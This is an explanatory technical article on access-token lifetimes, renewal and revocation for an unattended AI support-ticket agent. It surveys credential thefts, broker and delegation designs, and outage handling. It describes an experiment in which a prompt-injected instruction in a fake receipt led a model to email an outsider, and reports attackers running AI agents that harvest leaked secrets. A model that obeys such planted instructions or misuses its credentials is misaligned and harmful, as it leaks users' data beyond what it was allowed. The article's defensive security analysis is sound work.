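Expiry can stop a misled agent if each permission lapses as soon as the agent has finished with it. In *CreepScope*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave a small language model a simulated task of reading an email, drafting a reply, sending it and archiving the thread. After the legitimate send, a fake delivery receipt contained an instruction to send a second message to an outsider. The model sent the second message in all nine runs where permission to send lasted until the end of the task, but in none of the three runs where each permission expired after its step.

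That test was very small and relied on a list, prepared in advance, of exactly which permission each step needed. The task also required only one send. The ticket agent has to send replies all night, so even if its permission to send expired after every ticket, it would get that permission back for the next one.

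## What real credential thefts show about token expiry

In several of the largest recent thefts, the thief could produce new access tokens, so shortening the tokens' lifetime would have achieved little. Expiry would have helped most where a copied token sat for days or months before a thief used it.

### Thefts that included a way to get new tokens

Drift, an AI chat agent from the sales software company Salesloft, held OAuth tokens for its customers' accounts at other services, mainly the customer database Salesforce. In *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, Google's investigators (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) found that a thief misused those tokens from as early as August 8, 2025, until at least August 18. The thief counted the records in customers' Salesforce accounts and then exported large volumes of them. On August 20, Salesloft and Salesforce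 revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organizations.

Google did not report how long the tokens lasted or when the thief took them. To keep going for ten days, the thief must have had long-lived access tokens, renewed them with stolen refresh tokens, or kept taking new ones from Drift's systems. One-hour access tokens would have helped only in the first case. Renewal seems the most likely explanation because the thief also had refresh tokens, so a shorter access-token lifetime would probably have made no difference.

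The Drift case does show one advantage of expiry over revocation, which is that expiry also applies to tokens responders don't know are at risk. The first round of revocations, on August 20, came before anyone knew the theft went beyond Salesforce. On August 28, Google confirmed that the thief had also taken tokens for Drift's email integration and had used them on August 9 to read mail in a few Google Workspace accounts. Google revoked those tokens in response.

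In October 2026, someone stole the credential of an unattended tool much like the ticket agent. The tool, a backup service sold by ConnectWise, copies customers' Microsoft 365 mail and files with no user present and identifies itself to Microsoft with its own credential. IntelFusions' *Stolen ConnectWise backup credential opens 162 M365 tenants* (2026) summarizes the findings of Huntress, a security company. On October 15 the thief requested access tokens for one customer after another, a few seconds apart. By the next evening, Huntress had confirmed unauthorized sign-ins at 162 customers. The count later reached 173, according to The Hacker News' *Hackers Use Compromised ConnectWise Credential* (2026), and then nearly 1,000, according to Security Buzz's *One Stolen ConnectWise Credential Reached Nearly 1,000 Microsoft 365 Tenants* (2026).

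The thief could request a new token whenever an old one expired, so five-minute tokens would have been about as useful to the thief as one-hour tokens. ConnectWise issued an advisory on October 17 and suspended the service. Kovar (2026) reports in *ConnectWise CTO* that the company finished restoring the service on October 28. Shutting out the thief also disrupted legitimate backups for about a week and a half.

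Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) attributes the ConnectWise theft to a group it calls Storm-0940. The group used ARTEX, an open-source framework that lets language models run security-testing tools.

Attackers have also used ARTEX to find credentials that developers left in public code. Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) describes attackers searching GitHub for OAuth application secrets, the kind of credential the ticket agent uses to renew its tokens. Their agents then acted as those applications inside the victims' systems. Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets* (2026) reports that one agent began taking data from Azure Key Vault, where companies store other secrets, five minutes after starting its search. When some requests failed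 because they specified the wrong software version, the agent corrected them without human help and succeeded about 28 seconds later.

Those five minutes run from the start of the search, and the secret might have been on GitHub for an hour or for three years before that. To measure time to first use, somebody would have to leak keys on purpose and record when a stranger first tried them. GitGuardian, which sponsored the Help Net Security article, planted nine credentials in a simulated repository, but it was testing whether an ARTEX agent could find them without a dedicated secrets scanner. It concluded that general abilities such as running shell commands are enough.

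In the ARTEX cases, the application secret's lifetime was the one that mattered. Jones (2026) reports in *Hackers enlist Artex to scan GitHub repositories for exposed secrets* that from October 28 the attackers signed in with compromised "but still-valid" credentials. An expired secret would have been useless to them, regardless of how long the access tokens lasted.

Refresh tokens can stay valid after a password change. Daily Security Review's *EvilTokens Service Breaches 340 Microsoft 365 Orgs via OAuth Tokens* reports that after victims of EvilTokens, a criminal phishing service, reset their passwords, the thieves kept reading their mail, in some cases for weeks or months. A fixed expiry date for the refresh tokens would have shortened that access.

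### Tokens replayed within minutes

Between July 14 and September 22, 2026, attackers broke into 97 Microsoft 365 accounts at 79 organizations by replaying stolen sign-in tokens. The Hacker News' *Microsoft 365 Token-Replay Attacks Compromise 97 Accounts at 79 Organizations* (2026), again drawing on Huntress's research, describes the main method. A fake login page passed the victim's password and second factor to the real one. The attackers kept the token Microsoft issued and replayed it from their own devices within minutes.

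A fake login page captures a token when it is new, so the thief can use it for nearly its whole lifetime, which is longer than assumed in the exposure formulas.

The attackers used the time to set up access that did not depend on the token. They registered at least 48 of their own devices in the victims' directories and added authenticator apps to the accounts. In at least 19 organizations, they removed the victim's second factor and registered a new one within three hours of first signing in. In one case, a new authenticator was active in less than 51 minutes.

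An eight-hour token would have left enough time for all of these changes. A one-hour token would have stopped some of the slower attackers, but they could probably have worked faster. In one ConnectWise customer's account, an application gave itself administrator rights and a script then added new secrets to two other applications, all in about five minutes. Huntress has not established that the same thief did this. The new secrets expire in 2028, so a few minutes with a token that permits creating credentials can give its holder two years of access.

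Many thieves don't take that step. Microsoft describes a group it calls Storm-2755, which used search results and advertisements to lure people to a fake login page and then tried to redirect their wages. The group kept its access by replaying each stolen session token on a schedule until someone revoked the session. It changed passwords or second factors on only a smaller set of accounts, so that it could still get in after the token expired. On the other accounts, an earlier expiry would have shortened the misuse if the limit was fixed. A session that ends only after inactivity might never end while a program keeps replaying the token.

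The ticket agent has one advantage over these victims. Its token covers tickets, customer records and replies, but does not let anyone register a device or create a client secret. A thief with only that token could still copy many records, but would lose access when it expired.

### Copies that wait for a thief

LiteLLM is a Python library that lets programs call many companies' language models in the same way. On March 24, 2026, attackers uploaded two malicious versions of it to PyPI, the main registry for Python packages. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the attackers appear to have uploaded them directly, bypassing the official release process. The LiteLLM team believes they got in through Trivy, an already compromised security scanner that ran in its build system.

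Integrity360 dates the uploads to 10:39 and 10:52 UTC and attributes them to a stolen PyPI token. It also says the attackers registered a web domain imitating LiteLLM's between March 20 and 23, which suggests that they had prepared. If they already had the token by then, a 15-minute token would have expired before the uploads. The token was probably long-lived. Halting Problems' *LiteLLM Python SDK PyPI Hijacking & Cascading Trust Failure* says so, citing the security company Datadog, but LiteLLM's own notice gives no lifetime and leaves open whether the attackers had taken over a maintainer's whole account.

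So expiry would probably have prevented this upload, but it might not have prevented a different one. Attackers who could read the build system's memory could have waited for the next short-lived token and used it at once. They would have had to do this while a release was running, rather than at a time of their choosing.

Accounts differ on how long the packages were available. LiteLLM says PyPI quarantined them after about 40 minutes. A British health service alert, *LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromise*, puts the quarantine at 13:38 UTC, about three hours after the first upload. Integrity360 says researchers discovered the attack at 11:48, which is also hard to reconcile with 40 minutes. LiteLLM advises anyone who installed the library between 10:39 and 16:00 without pinning the version to check whether they were affected.

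The packages contained a program for stealing more credentials. It searched for cloud credentials, SSH keys, database passwords, Kubernetes tokens (credentials for a system that runs software on groups of machines) and anything in environment variables, where programs commonly keep secrets. If the ticket agent's machine had installed the library at eleven in the morning, the last one-hour token from the night's run would have been useless, having expired by seven. But the thief could have used a client secret from an environment variable to request new tokens.

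The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) reports that TeamPCP, the group Integrity360 holds responsible for the LiteLLM uploads, sells what it steals or passes it to extortion gangs. A stolen token is useful to a buyer only if it is still valid after the sale. Even a short-lived token could still be valid after a handover as fast as the 22 seconds in Kutscher's figures, but a token that the seller holds for a day must last much longer.

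The Drift thief was also looking for old copies of credentials. Larsen and colleagues think the theft was mainly meant to collect credentials. The exported records included support cases, and the thief searched them for passwords, Snowflake tokens and long-term Amazon cloud keys. People paste these into support tickets when they ask for help. A one-hour token pasted in June would have been harmless in August, while a permanent key would still have worked. The ticket agent's own tickets probably contain a few such keys.

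Many leaked credentials remain usable for years. In January 2026, GitGuardian found that 64% of the credentials leaked in 2022 were still unrevoked, only slightly below the 70% in an earlier check reported by The Hacker News. If revocation continued at the average rate since 2022, about half would still work after five years. The sample contains only credentials that worked when GitGuardian first checked them, so tokens that expire within an hour would rarely appear in it, and the 64% reflects what happens when people have to remember to revoke credentials.

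The number of leaked secrets is also growing. GitGuardian counted about 29 million secrets written into public GitHub code in 2025 (Salivio, 2026, *AI surge drives record secrets sprawl across GitHub*). That year, 1.27 million of the exposures it found in public code were credentials for AI services, 81% more than the year before. It also found 24,008 different secrets in public configuration files for the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting AI tools to other services.

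### Sorting the cases

One widely reported theft does not fit any group. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* first reported the case, in which AI agents compromised thousands of credentials in under six hours. The attacker began by breaking into one organization's cloud systems. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* describes how the attacker then assembled the agents there from a coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of written instructions. The agents fixed their own errors and changed network addresses without an operator. Their traffic came from the victim's own addresses, so it looked legitimate.

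According to ITPro, the six hours covered planning and building the system as well as running it. The figure therefore measures how quickly an attacker can collect credentials, not how soon anyone used them. If the attacker had waited until the end to use the credentials, one-hour tokens collected early would have expired, but agents that tried each token as they found it would have lost hardly any to expiry.

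| Theft | What the thief had | Known timing | Likely effect of access tokens lasting minutes or hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM upload | Probably a PyPI publishing token | Preparation by March 23, 2026; uploads on March 24 | Prevented, if the thief already had the token on March 23 |
| Microsoft 365 token replay | New sign-in tokens | Replayed within minutes | Shortened, unless the thief had already added a device or authenticator |
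| Storm-2755 | Session tokens | Replayed on a schedule until revocation | Shortened for most accounts |
| Salesloft Drift | Access and refresh tokens | Misuse August 8–18, 2025; main revocation August 20 | Probably none |
| EvilTokens | Refresh tokens | Access for weeks or months | None |
| ConnectWise | The application's own credential | Token requests on October 15, 2026; advisory on October 17 | None |
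| ARTEX searches of GitHub | Application secrets | Data theft five minutes after one search began | None |
| Six-hour harvest | Thousands of credentials of unknown type | Collected in under six hours | Unknown |

The last column covers only access tokens. Earlier expiry of the refresh tokens or application secrets would have shortened some of the thefts marked "none" and prevented any in which the thief found the credential after it had expired.

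These cases are a biased sample because companies and investigators mostly publish thefts that succeeded and did serious harm. Thefts in which the thief could keep renewing tokens are probably over-represented, since renewal gives the thief more time to do harm and reach more victims. When a thief tries an expired token, the service returns an error, and usually nobody investigates. The Microsoft 365 attackers made more than 200,000 login attempts and signed in successfully 497 times. Some of the failed attempts may have used expired tokens, and lists of victims would not include the attacks that expiry stopped.

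## Renewing tokens when nobody is present

A 15-minute access token gives little protection against a thief who also has the permanent secret that renews it, as the ConnectWise theft showed. But an unattended tool needs some credential to renew its tokens. The company can choose what that credential is, which machine holds it and what the issuer checks before accepting it. Those choices determine what a thief has to steal, how long the stolen credential stays useful and who can stop the renewals.

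### A stored client secret

The ticket agent renews its token with a client secret, which its program reads from a file or an environment variable. A thief who copies the secret can use it until an administrator changes it or disables the agent's account with the issuer, or until it expires, if it has an expiry date. Changing the secret also stops the agent until somebody installs the new one.

Moving the secret into a separate password store helps only if the agent can open the store without another stored secret. Otherwise, a thief can steal that second secret and use it to open the store.

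Kasselman and colleagues rule out the ticket agent's arrangement. The July 2026 version of their draft says an agent requesting its own token should identify itself with credentials tied to a cryptographic key, "not with the use of static, long-lived client secrets". The agent signs a short statement with the key and sends only the statement, so the key never crosses the network or ends up in the issuer's logs. But if the key is long-lived, a thief who can read it from the agent's disk still gets lasting access.

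### A rotating refresh token

If a person granted the access, the tool can renew it with a refresh token. Under rotation, the issuer replaces the refresh token at every renewal and refuses the old one. *Delegated Refresh Tokens for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Zhu and Berg, 2026) proposes detailed rules for jobs that continue after the person has gone offline. The draft comes from the software company Atlassian and is not an IETF standard.

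To renew access, a thief needs the current refresh token and the tool's own credential, if it has one. Suppose a support manager authorized the ticket agent, which renews on the hour, and a thief copies what is needed at 01:10. At 01:20 the thief exchanges the refresh token for a new access token and a new refresh token. At 02:00 the agent presents the old refresh token. The issuer recognizes the reuse and should cancel every refresh token descended from the original. The thief then cannot renew again, though an access token already issued may work until it expires. The agent also loses access, because the issuer cannot tell which of the two is the thief.

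This alarm works only if the agent presents its refresh token again after the theft. If the thief copies the token at 05:10, after the agent's last renewal of the night, the agent never presents it again and the issuer detects no reuse.

Zhu and Berg limit such a theft with two rules. First, the tool must revoke its refresh token as soon as the task finishes, fails or is cancelled, and revoking any token in the series cancels all of them, including the thief's. Second, the issuer must set a final deadline at the start that no later renewal can extend. In the draft's worked example, access tokens last an hour and the deadline is eight hours after the original token's issue time. With that deadline, the 05:10 thief could not renew after 06:00, even if the agent crashed without revoking anything.

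Stopping renewal is also easier than with a client secret. The issuer or the tool can stop it, and the manager can stop it by withdrawing permission, provided the issuer checks for withdrawn permission.

### An identity proved by the platform

The platform that runs the agent can confirm its identity, as in Anthropic's identity federation, so the agent doesn't need to store a secret. Kasselman and colleagues recommend this approach and point to SPIFFE, a widely used set of standards for identifying programs. After checking the program, the platform issues a short-lived identity document with a new key.

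Kasselman and colleagues' draft says that an agent's credentials should be short-lived and must have an explicit expiry time, but it doesn't specify how long they should last. It treats each issuance or renewal as a chance to reassess the agent's software, configuration and surroundings, and the result can affect whether the agent gets a credential and how long it lasts. For example, a company could give the ticket agent a one-hour credential when its software matches the approved version and no credential when the software has changed unexpectedly. The draft now continues as draft-ietf-wimse-aims in WIMSE, the IETF's working group on workload identity.

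An attacker who copies the identity document, and its key if it has one, can use them only until the document expires. To keep renewing, the attacker must take over the platform or run code on the agent's machine that the platform wrongly identifies as the agent. The platform's administrators can stop renewal by removing the agent's registration, and the issuer can stop accepting the agent's identity. Removing the attacker from the machine also ends the attacker's renewals, whereas an attacker who had copied a client secret could keep renewing after being removed.

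Kasselman et al. and Lodderstedt et al. both offer short token lifetimes as a substitute for revocation, but this only works if some check blocks the next renewal. A platform check probably wouldn't block a ticket agent that had just read a malicious ticket, because the agent would still be the approved program on the approved machine.

### A broker that holds the lasting credential

Many services accept only their own keys, not platform identities. For these services, a credential broker can store the key and authenticate the agent by its platform identity.

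*Credential Broker for Agents (CB4A)* (Hartman, 2026) sets out a detailed design. Its main example is an agent that needs to post a weekly summary in a Slack channel.

The agent first sends the broker a signed request for a 60-second token. The request lists the service, the action, the channel and the permission the agent needs, along with a description, "Post weekly standup summary". The broker must log the description but ignore it when deciding whether to issue the token, because a compromised agent could write a convincing description.

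Next, one part of the broker makes the policy decision by verifying the agent's identity and comparing the requested action with the company's rules and the agent's past behaviour. This part has no access to credentials, so someone who breaks into it could approve requests but could not read the stored keys.

Some requests also need a person:

| Request | Who approves it |
|---|---|
| Low-risk, already authorized and typical of the agent | The broker, in under 10 milliseconds |
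| Moderate-risk or unusual | A person, who gets a notification and by default has five minutes before the broker refuses |
| High-risk, destructive or administrative | A person, using a second factor such as a hardware security key |

At night, the last two rows work only if somebody is on call, and Hartman suggests sending after-hours requests to that person. If nobody is, an unattended agent gets only the tokens that the broker approves automatically. The company may want exactly that, since the ticket agent could keep filing tickets while a request to export the customer list timed out.

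After the broker approves a request, a separate part of the broker fetches the long-lived credential from a vault, uses it to get a short-lived token from the service, and erases the credential from memory. The agent receives the token and calls Slack directly.

The 60-second token cannot be renewed, so when it expires the agent must prove its identity again and submit a new request, which goes through the policy decision again. An agent that needed continuous access for eight hours would make 480 requests. The broker could approve that many automatically, but no person could review them properly.

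For services that cannot issue short-lived tokens, the broker adds the real key to each call and forwards it. The agent never holds the key, but every call takes a longer route through a broker that might fail. As a last resort, the broker can hand over the real key and schedule its cancellation. Hartman discourages this because the key stays live indefinitely if the cancellation fails.

An outsider who copies a token from the agent's machine can use it for less than a minute. Hartman also wants the tokens to be sender-constrained. But an intruder who stays on the machine can keep requesting tokens as the agent, and the broker will grant the requests that look normal. The company can stop this by changing one rule at the broker.

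An attacker gains far more by breaking into the broker. Hartman rates this the most severe threat to the design, and accepts that the broker must briefly hold each lasting credential in memory while it obtains a token. He opens with the LiteLLM attack as a warning about keeping many keys in one process, but a broker also gathers many keys in one place. Using a broker is worthwhile if the company can guard it better than it can guard secrets on every agent's machine. A company with dozens of agents probably can. For a single ticket agent, a platform identity that the services accept directly would be simpler and leave less to defend.

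Hartman's draft is an individual submission that no IETF group has endorsed. Its only version, dated 29 March 2026, expired on 30 September, and no successor seems to have appeared. The gateway project agentgateway (2026) used the draft as the starting point for its own explanation of how a broker can attach credentials to an agent's calls.

Sweeney's *Credential Delegation Protocol for AI Agents in Multi-System Environments* (2026) is also an individual draft, and he calls Hartman's broker the closest design to his own. In Sweeney's design, tokens should last 15 minutes and never more than an hour. The agent presents its token to a server, which makes the call with the stored credential and returns only the response. If the user revokes a token, the server must cancel it within one second and any tokens derived from it within five.

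Zhu and Berg let an agent hold a long-lived refresh token but set rules for it, some of which the agent's own program has to follow. Sweeney keeps refresh tokens in the vault so that the agent never holds one. The vault seems safer for an agent that reads tickets from strangers all night, because the rule about revoking the refresh token promptly is only as reliable as the program that holds the token.

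### Auth0 and Fermilab

Auth0, which sells login services, has built a token vault for background agents. Its *Token Vault Privileged Worker* describes the product, which is in early access. Suppose an agent searches a user's Gmail overnight for tax receipts. Google's refresh token for that user stays in the vault. The agent identifies itself with a private key or a certificate, names the user and the service it needs, and receives a short-lived access token.

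A thief would have to steal the agent's private key, and the company can require that requests come from particular network addresses, so the key would not work from anywhere else. Auth0 also rejects repeated requests, and blocks requests if it cannot check for repeats. Each agent's credential covers at most five connections to outside services and 20 scopes. The limits Auth0 announced do not restrict the number of users, so a thief with a working key might still reach many people's mail through one Gmail connection. That access would last until the company replaced the key or disabled the agent.

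Dykstra, Altunay and colleagues (2025) report in *Fermilab's Transition to Token Authentication* that all computing jobs started at Fermilab, the American particle physics laboratory, have used tokens since early 2023. These are batch jobs, not AI agents, but they have the same renewal problem because scripts submit many of them with nobody present.

Their access tokens last three hours. Each job carries one to whatever machine it runs on, so these tokens are the most exposed to theft. The laboratory chose three hours rather than a shorter lifetime to give its staff time to step in if one of the services has a problem.

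Several longer-lived credentials stand behind each three-hour token:

| Credential | Where Fermilab keeps it | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Access token | In the jobs, on many machines | 3 hours |
| Short vault token | On machines that submit jobs | 7 days |
| Long vault token | On the scheduling servers | 28 days |
| Refresh token | In a central vault | 4 weeks, renewable without limit |
| Kerberos login credential for scripts | On one secured server | Indefinitely |

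The holder of a vault token can get an access token from the vault, which uses a stored refresh token to obtain it. Bhat and Dykstra (2025), in *A Managed Tokens Service for Securely Keeping and Distributing Grid Tokens*, describe a secured server that keeps scripts supplied with vault tokens. An operator signs in through a browser once, when a script first needs access. After that, the server uses its credential for Kerberos, a long-established network login system, to renew the other credentials, and copies new vault tokens to the machines that need them. The service has run since November 2022 with very few major problems.

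Credentials last longer when they are kept on fewer, better-guarded machines. This is sensible, but it means the three-hour limit applies only to a stolen access token. Someone who copied a new vault token from a machine that submits jobs could use it to get access tokens for a week. Someone who stole the Kerberos credential could keep renewing tokens until Fermilab disabled the credential.

### One lasting permission, a new token for each run

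The ticket agent runs every night, and its owner doesn't want to authorize each run. She could sign one long-lived permission, but if the agent could act on it directly, a thief could use a stolen copy for months.

*Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Kaul, Lan and Gupta, 2026) describes a system called AgentBound that uses two kinds of delegation. The owner signs a "standing delegation", which specifies the agent, its maximum permissions, its schedule and a final expiry date. Services don't accept the standing delegation as authority to act. It can only be used to create a short-lived "task delegation" at the start of each run.

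Before creating a task delegation, the system fetches the owner's current rules for the agent and records in the delegation which version applies. If the owner decides on Tuesday afternoon that the agent may no longer send attachments, Tuesday night's run starts under the new rule without anyone authorizing the agent again. According to the paper, a rule change reaches the agent at its next run, so a change at midnight might not apply until the following evening. Splitting the night into eight one-hour tasks would cut that wait to an hour at most. The paper proposes a benchmark for AgentBound but has no results yet, and it excludes defence against prompt injection.

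A token created from a lasting permission should never outlive it. Otherwise the permission ends and the access continues. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, makes this a fixed rule, writing τ for the length of time a delegation lasts:

τ(child) ≤ τ(parent)

The issuer should compare when the token and the owner's permission end, not how long each lasts. Suppose the permission for tonight starts at 22:00 and lasts eight hours, and the agent gets a one-hour token at 05:30. The token's lifetime is shorter than the permission's, as the rule requires, but the token expires at 06:30, half an hour after the permission. To prevent this, the issuer should give the token its normal lifetime or the time left on the permission, whichever is shorter, which in this case is 30 minutes.

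The late token would do no harm in Tallam's own system, which checks every action against the whole chain of delegations and blocks it if any link has expired. A service that validates tokens offline checks only the token's own expiry time, so it would accept the late token until 06:30.

Tallam also bans permissions with no end date. For work that continues for months, a controller grants permission again at intervals and logs each grant.

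### Rechecking permission or just resetting the clock

An issuer can renew a token after checking only that the renewal credential is genuine and has not expired. The renewals would then continue even if the manager who authorized the ticket agent left the company that afternoon or an engineer cancelled the run at midnight.

Renewal limits what the agent can do only if the issuer checks whether company policy still allows the access, whether the task is still running, and whether the owner still permits the access and still has the authority to grant it.

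Zhu and Berg require the issuer to apply its current policy at every renewal and to consider the relevant state of the user, the tool, the session and the workflow. The issuer may refuse to issue a new token even if the refresh token is valid. Task status is the weak point, because their draft deliberately keeps the task's identifier from the issuer and leaves the tool to track which refresh token belongs to which task. The issuer therefore needs another way to check whether a task is still active.

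The job scheduler would be a good source of evidence that the task is still running. The agent would be a poor one, because a misled agent would treat whatever it was doing as its job and report that the task was continuing. For much the same purpose, Hartman ignores the agent's stated reasons.

According to Dykstra and colleagues, Fermilab keeps a database of who may do what and uses it to configure the token issuer, so removing a script's role from the database should prevent the script from getting another access token. The scheduling software refreshes tokens in running jobs, which ties those renewals to the task. But a vault token on a machine that submits jobs can still be used to get new access tokens after a job ends.

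Auth0 checks the agent's signature, permissions and network address, and requires a stated business purpose, which it logs. Its announcement mentions no check on whether the task is still running. If the user disconnected the application at Google, renewal would presumably stop, because the refresh token in the vault would no longer work.

When the issuer rechecks permission at each renewal, the token's lifetime determines how quickly a change takes effect. Suppose services check tokens offline and the owner withdraws permission at a random moment during the night. With a token lifetime of T, the agent keeps its access for T/2 on average and T at most. The average is about 30 minutes with one-hour tokens and 7.5 minutes with 15-minute tokens. If the issuer renews tokens without rechecking permission, the agent keeps its access until the run ends, whatever T is.

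Rechecking at each renewal also makes shorter token lifetimes somewhat useful against a misled agent. Suppose a malicious ticket misleads the agent at 22:10 and it starts reading ten times as many customer records as usual. With one-hour tokens issued on the hour, the issuer could compare this with the agent's normal behaviour and refuse the 23:00 renewal. With 15-minute tokens, there might be too little unusual activity by 22:15 to justify a refusal, but the issuer could refuse the 22:30 renewal and end the access half an hour sooner. If the malicious ticket led the agent to send only one customer's record in one reply, the agent would probably have sent it before any of these checks.

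## How short lifetimes interrupt work and how to prevent it

The overnight run can stop at any renewal. A 20-minute token needs a request every ten minutes if the ticket agent replaces each token halfway through its lifetime. That makes 48 requests in eight hours, counting the one at 22:00. If each request has a 0.1% chance of failing and the agent never retries, all 48 succeed with probability 0.999⁴⁸, so the run fails about 4.7% of the time.

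| Token lifetime | Token requests in eight hours | Chance the run fails, with no retries | Time left when renewal is due |
|---|---|---|---|
| 480 minutes | 2 | 0.2% | 4 hours |
| 60 minutes | 16 | 1.6% | 30 minutes |
| 20 minutes | 48 | 4.7% | 10 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 192 | 17% | 2.5 minutes |

Over a year, that is about 17 failed nights with 20-minute tokens and six with one-hour tokens. These failures usually aren't independent, because an issuer that is down at 02:00 is usually still down two seconds later. If they were, one retry per renewal would cut the 4.7% to about 0.005%. If the tool keeps retrying, the run stops only when an outage lasts longer than the time left on the current token.

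Under this schedule, a token with lifetime T has between T/2 and T left when an outage begins. An outage shorter than T/2 never interrupts the agent, and one longer than T always does, unless the run ends first. A 15-minute outage would stop an agent with 20-minute tokens half the time but would never stop one with one-hour tokens.

Renewing at a fixed time before expiry gives less protection. 1claw's software renews 60 seconds early, so an outage of just over a minute can interrupt work even when tokens last an hour. A fixed margin can also be too long for a short token. According to Releasebot's *Claude Code Updates & Release Notes*, Claude Code used to renew five-minute tokens for some connected services before every request, presumably because they always looked close to expiry. It now uses short-lived tokens for half their lifetime before renewing them.

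### When the issuer is down

On the night of October 19, 2025, a database failure at Amazon disrupted the service that issues temporary credentials for AWS, its cloud platform. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* reports two 88-minute periods of errors and delays at the credential service in Northern Virginia, from 11:51 p.m. to 1:19 a.m. Pacific time and from 8:31 to 9:59 the next morning.

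If the ticket agent had relied on that service and run on Pacific time, its last renewal with 20-minute tokens would have been at 23:50, and it would have stopped from 00:10 until as late as 01:19. With one-hour tokens, it would have renewed at 23:30 and stopped at 00:30, saving 20 minutes of work. An eight-hour token would have outlasted the problem. But it would have helped only if the ticket service was still working, and much else in the region was failing. An engineer woken to fix the agent might also have been stuck, because people had trouble signing in to the AWS console until 01:25.

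Expired credentials also prolonged the outage at Redshift, Amazon's data warehouse. When a Redshift machine's credentials expire without being refreshed, an automatic process replaces the machine. New machines could not start that night, so the replacements stalled and left some customers' systems unavailable. Most customers could run queries again by 2:21 a.m. on October 20, but AWS did not finish restoring the stalled systems until 4:05 a.m. on October 21. Waiting for the credential service to recover might have been better than replacing machines that were otherwise working.

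Microsoft had a longer outage on February 3, 2026, in the service that gives programs on its Azure cloud an identity and tokens. *Azure status history* (2026) says customers in the East US and West US regions had trouble getting tokens until 06:05 UTC. Microsoft's later entry puts the start at 00:08 UTC, so the outage lasted almost six hours.

For a ticket agent on US Eastern time, that was 7:08 p.m. to 1:05 a.m. If the agent could not get its first token at 10 p.m., it would have lost three hours whatever the token's lifetime. Renewing early only protects a run that has already started. To protect the start, the scheduler could request a test token in the late afternoon, while someone is still there to deal with a failure, and keep trying after 10 p.m. instead of cancelling the night's run.

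Token problems had affected the same Azure service a year earlier. According to a Microsoft notice reposted by Graphisoft (2025), some customers could not request tokens starting at 16:48 UTC on February 26, 2025.

### Retries and request limits

The 2026 Azure token outage began just after Microsoft had dealt with another outage, when a large spike in traffic overwhelmed the identity service. When a token issuer comes back, every waiting program may request a token at once, and programs that retry immediately add to the load.

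The usual remedy is to wait a random time before each retry and to widen the range after each failure. For example, the ticket agent could wait up to two seconds, then up to four, then up to eight, to a maximum of one minute. With ten minutes left on its token, it would still get plenty of attempts. A blog post about the outage, *Azure VM AKS Platform Bug When the Retry Storm Becomes the Disaster*, also recommends circuit breakers, which temporarily stop a program from calling a failing service.

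Issuers may also limit how many tokens a customer can request. One agent making 48 requests a night is unlikely to reach the limit. But if 100 agents start at 22:00 and renew every ten minutes, the issuer gets 100 requests at nearly the same moment each time. Each agent could instead renew at a random point between 40% and 60% of the token's lifetime. For the first renewal of a 20-minute token, that spreads the 100 requests over four minutes, or one every 2.4 seconds on average.

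In the logs, an outage usually appears as timeouts or errors with codes in the 500s, and a request limit as error 429, "too many requests". In both cases, the request is worth retrying after any delay the issuer specifies. The OAuth error `invalid_grant` usually means the refresh token has expired, has been revoked or is no longer current, so sending the same token again won't help and may do harm.

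### Expiry in the middle of a job

A service normally checks a token when a request arrives, so a single slow request usually finishes even if the token expires before it is done. A job that involves several requests can fail partway through. The agent may download a long customer history in pages and have the seventh page refused. Or the ticket service may accept a request, put it in a queue and later pass the same token to the mail service, which rejects it because it has expired.

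The log then shows error 401, which means the service did not accept the credential. The accompanying message may state the cause. A user whose Claude integration stopped working in Xcode, Apple's programming software, posted one that began "OAuth token has expired" (*Claude integration in Xcode 26.4 results in 401 after some time*). If the 401s occur the same length of time after each token is issued, expiry is the likely cause.

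Before a long job, the agent should compare the time left on its token with how long the job usually takes, and renew the token first if the margin is small. As a backup, it can respond to a 401 by getting a new token and repeating the request once. According to the release notes *Long Sesh in Claude Max*, the coding agent Crush added this fallback after its token renewal only partly worked in sessions of eight hours or more. Short test sessions would not have revealed the problem.

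A tool can also renew its token successfully but keep using the old one. In *Cursor does not refresh OAuth access tokens for MCP Servers*, a user of the coding tool Cursor reports log entries showing a successful refresh every five minutes, while the tool kept calling services with an expired token. A program can make this problem easy to spot by logging each token's expiry time and a short fingerprint, both when it receives the token and when it uses it, but it should never log the token itself.

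An interruption is harder to repair when the token expires between two steps that belong together. Suppose the agent sends a customer a reply, and its token expires before it can mark the ticket as answered. If the run restarts from the ticket list, the customer gets a second reply. GitGuardian warns that a failed refresh in the middle of a workflow can leave partial writes and repeated actions.

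Saving progress solves part of the problem, because a restarted run can skip finished tickets and resume unfinished ones. Before sending a reply, the agent records the ticket number, the exact text of the reply and an identifier such as "ticket 4812, reply 1". After sending it, the agent records that the reply went out.

If the agent stops after sending the reply but before recording it, it may still send the reply again when it restarts. To prevent this, the agent can include the identifier in its request to the mail service. If the service has already handled that identifier, it returns the earlier result and sends nothing. Programmers call such an operation idempotent, meaning that repeating it has the same effect as doing it once. If the mail service doesn't support this, the agent can check the ticket for an existing reply before trying again, though it may miss one that is still in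 a queue.

Restarts need more care with an AI agent than with an ordinary script. If the language model drafts the reply again, the wording will probably change, and a service that checks for identical messages will miss the duplicate. The identifier should therefore be based on the ticket and the step, and the restarted run should reuse the saved text.

### Clocks that disagree

A service that checks tokens offline compares the expiry time with its own clock. If the customer database's clock is three minutes fast and the database allows no leeway, a 20-minute token works there for 17 minutes and a five-minute token for only two. If an agent renews five-minute tokens every two and a half minutes, its requests to the database would fail for the last 30 seconds of each cycle. One-hour tokens, also renewed halfway through their lifetime, would avoid these failures.

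If one service rejects a token as expired while others still accept it, that is a sign of a clock problem. A service whose clock is behind may instead reject a new token because the token's start time seems to be in the future.

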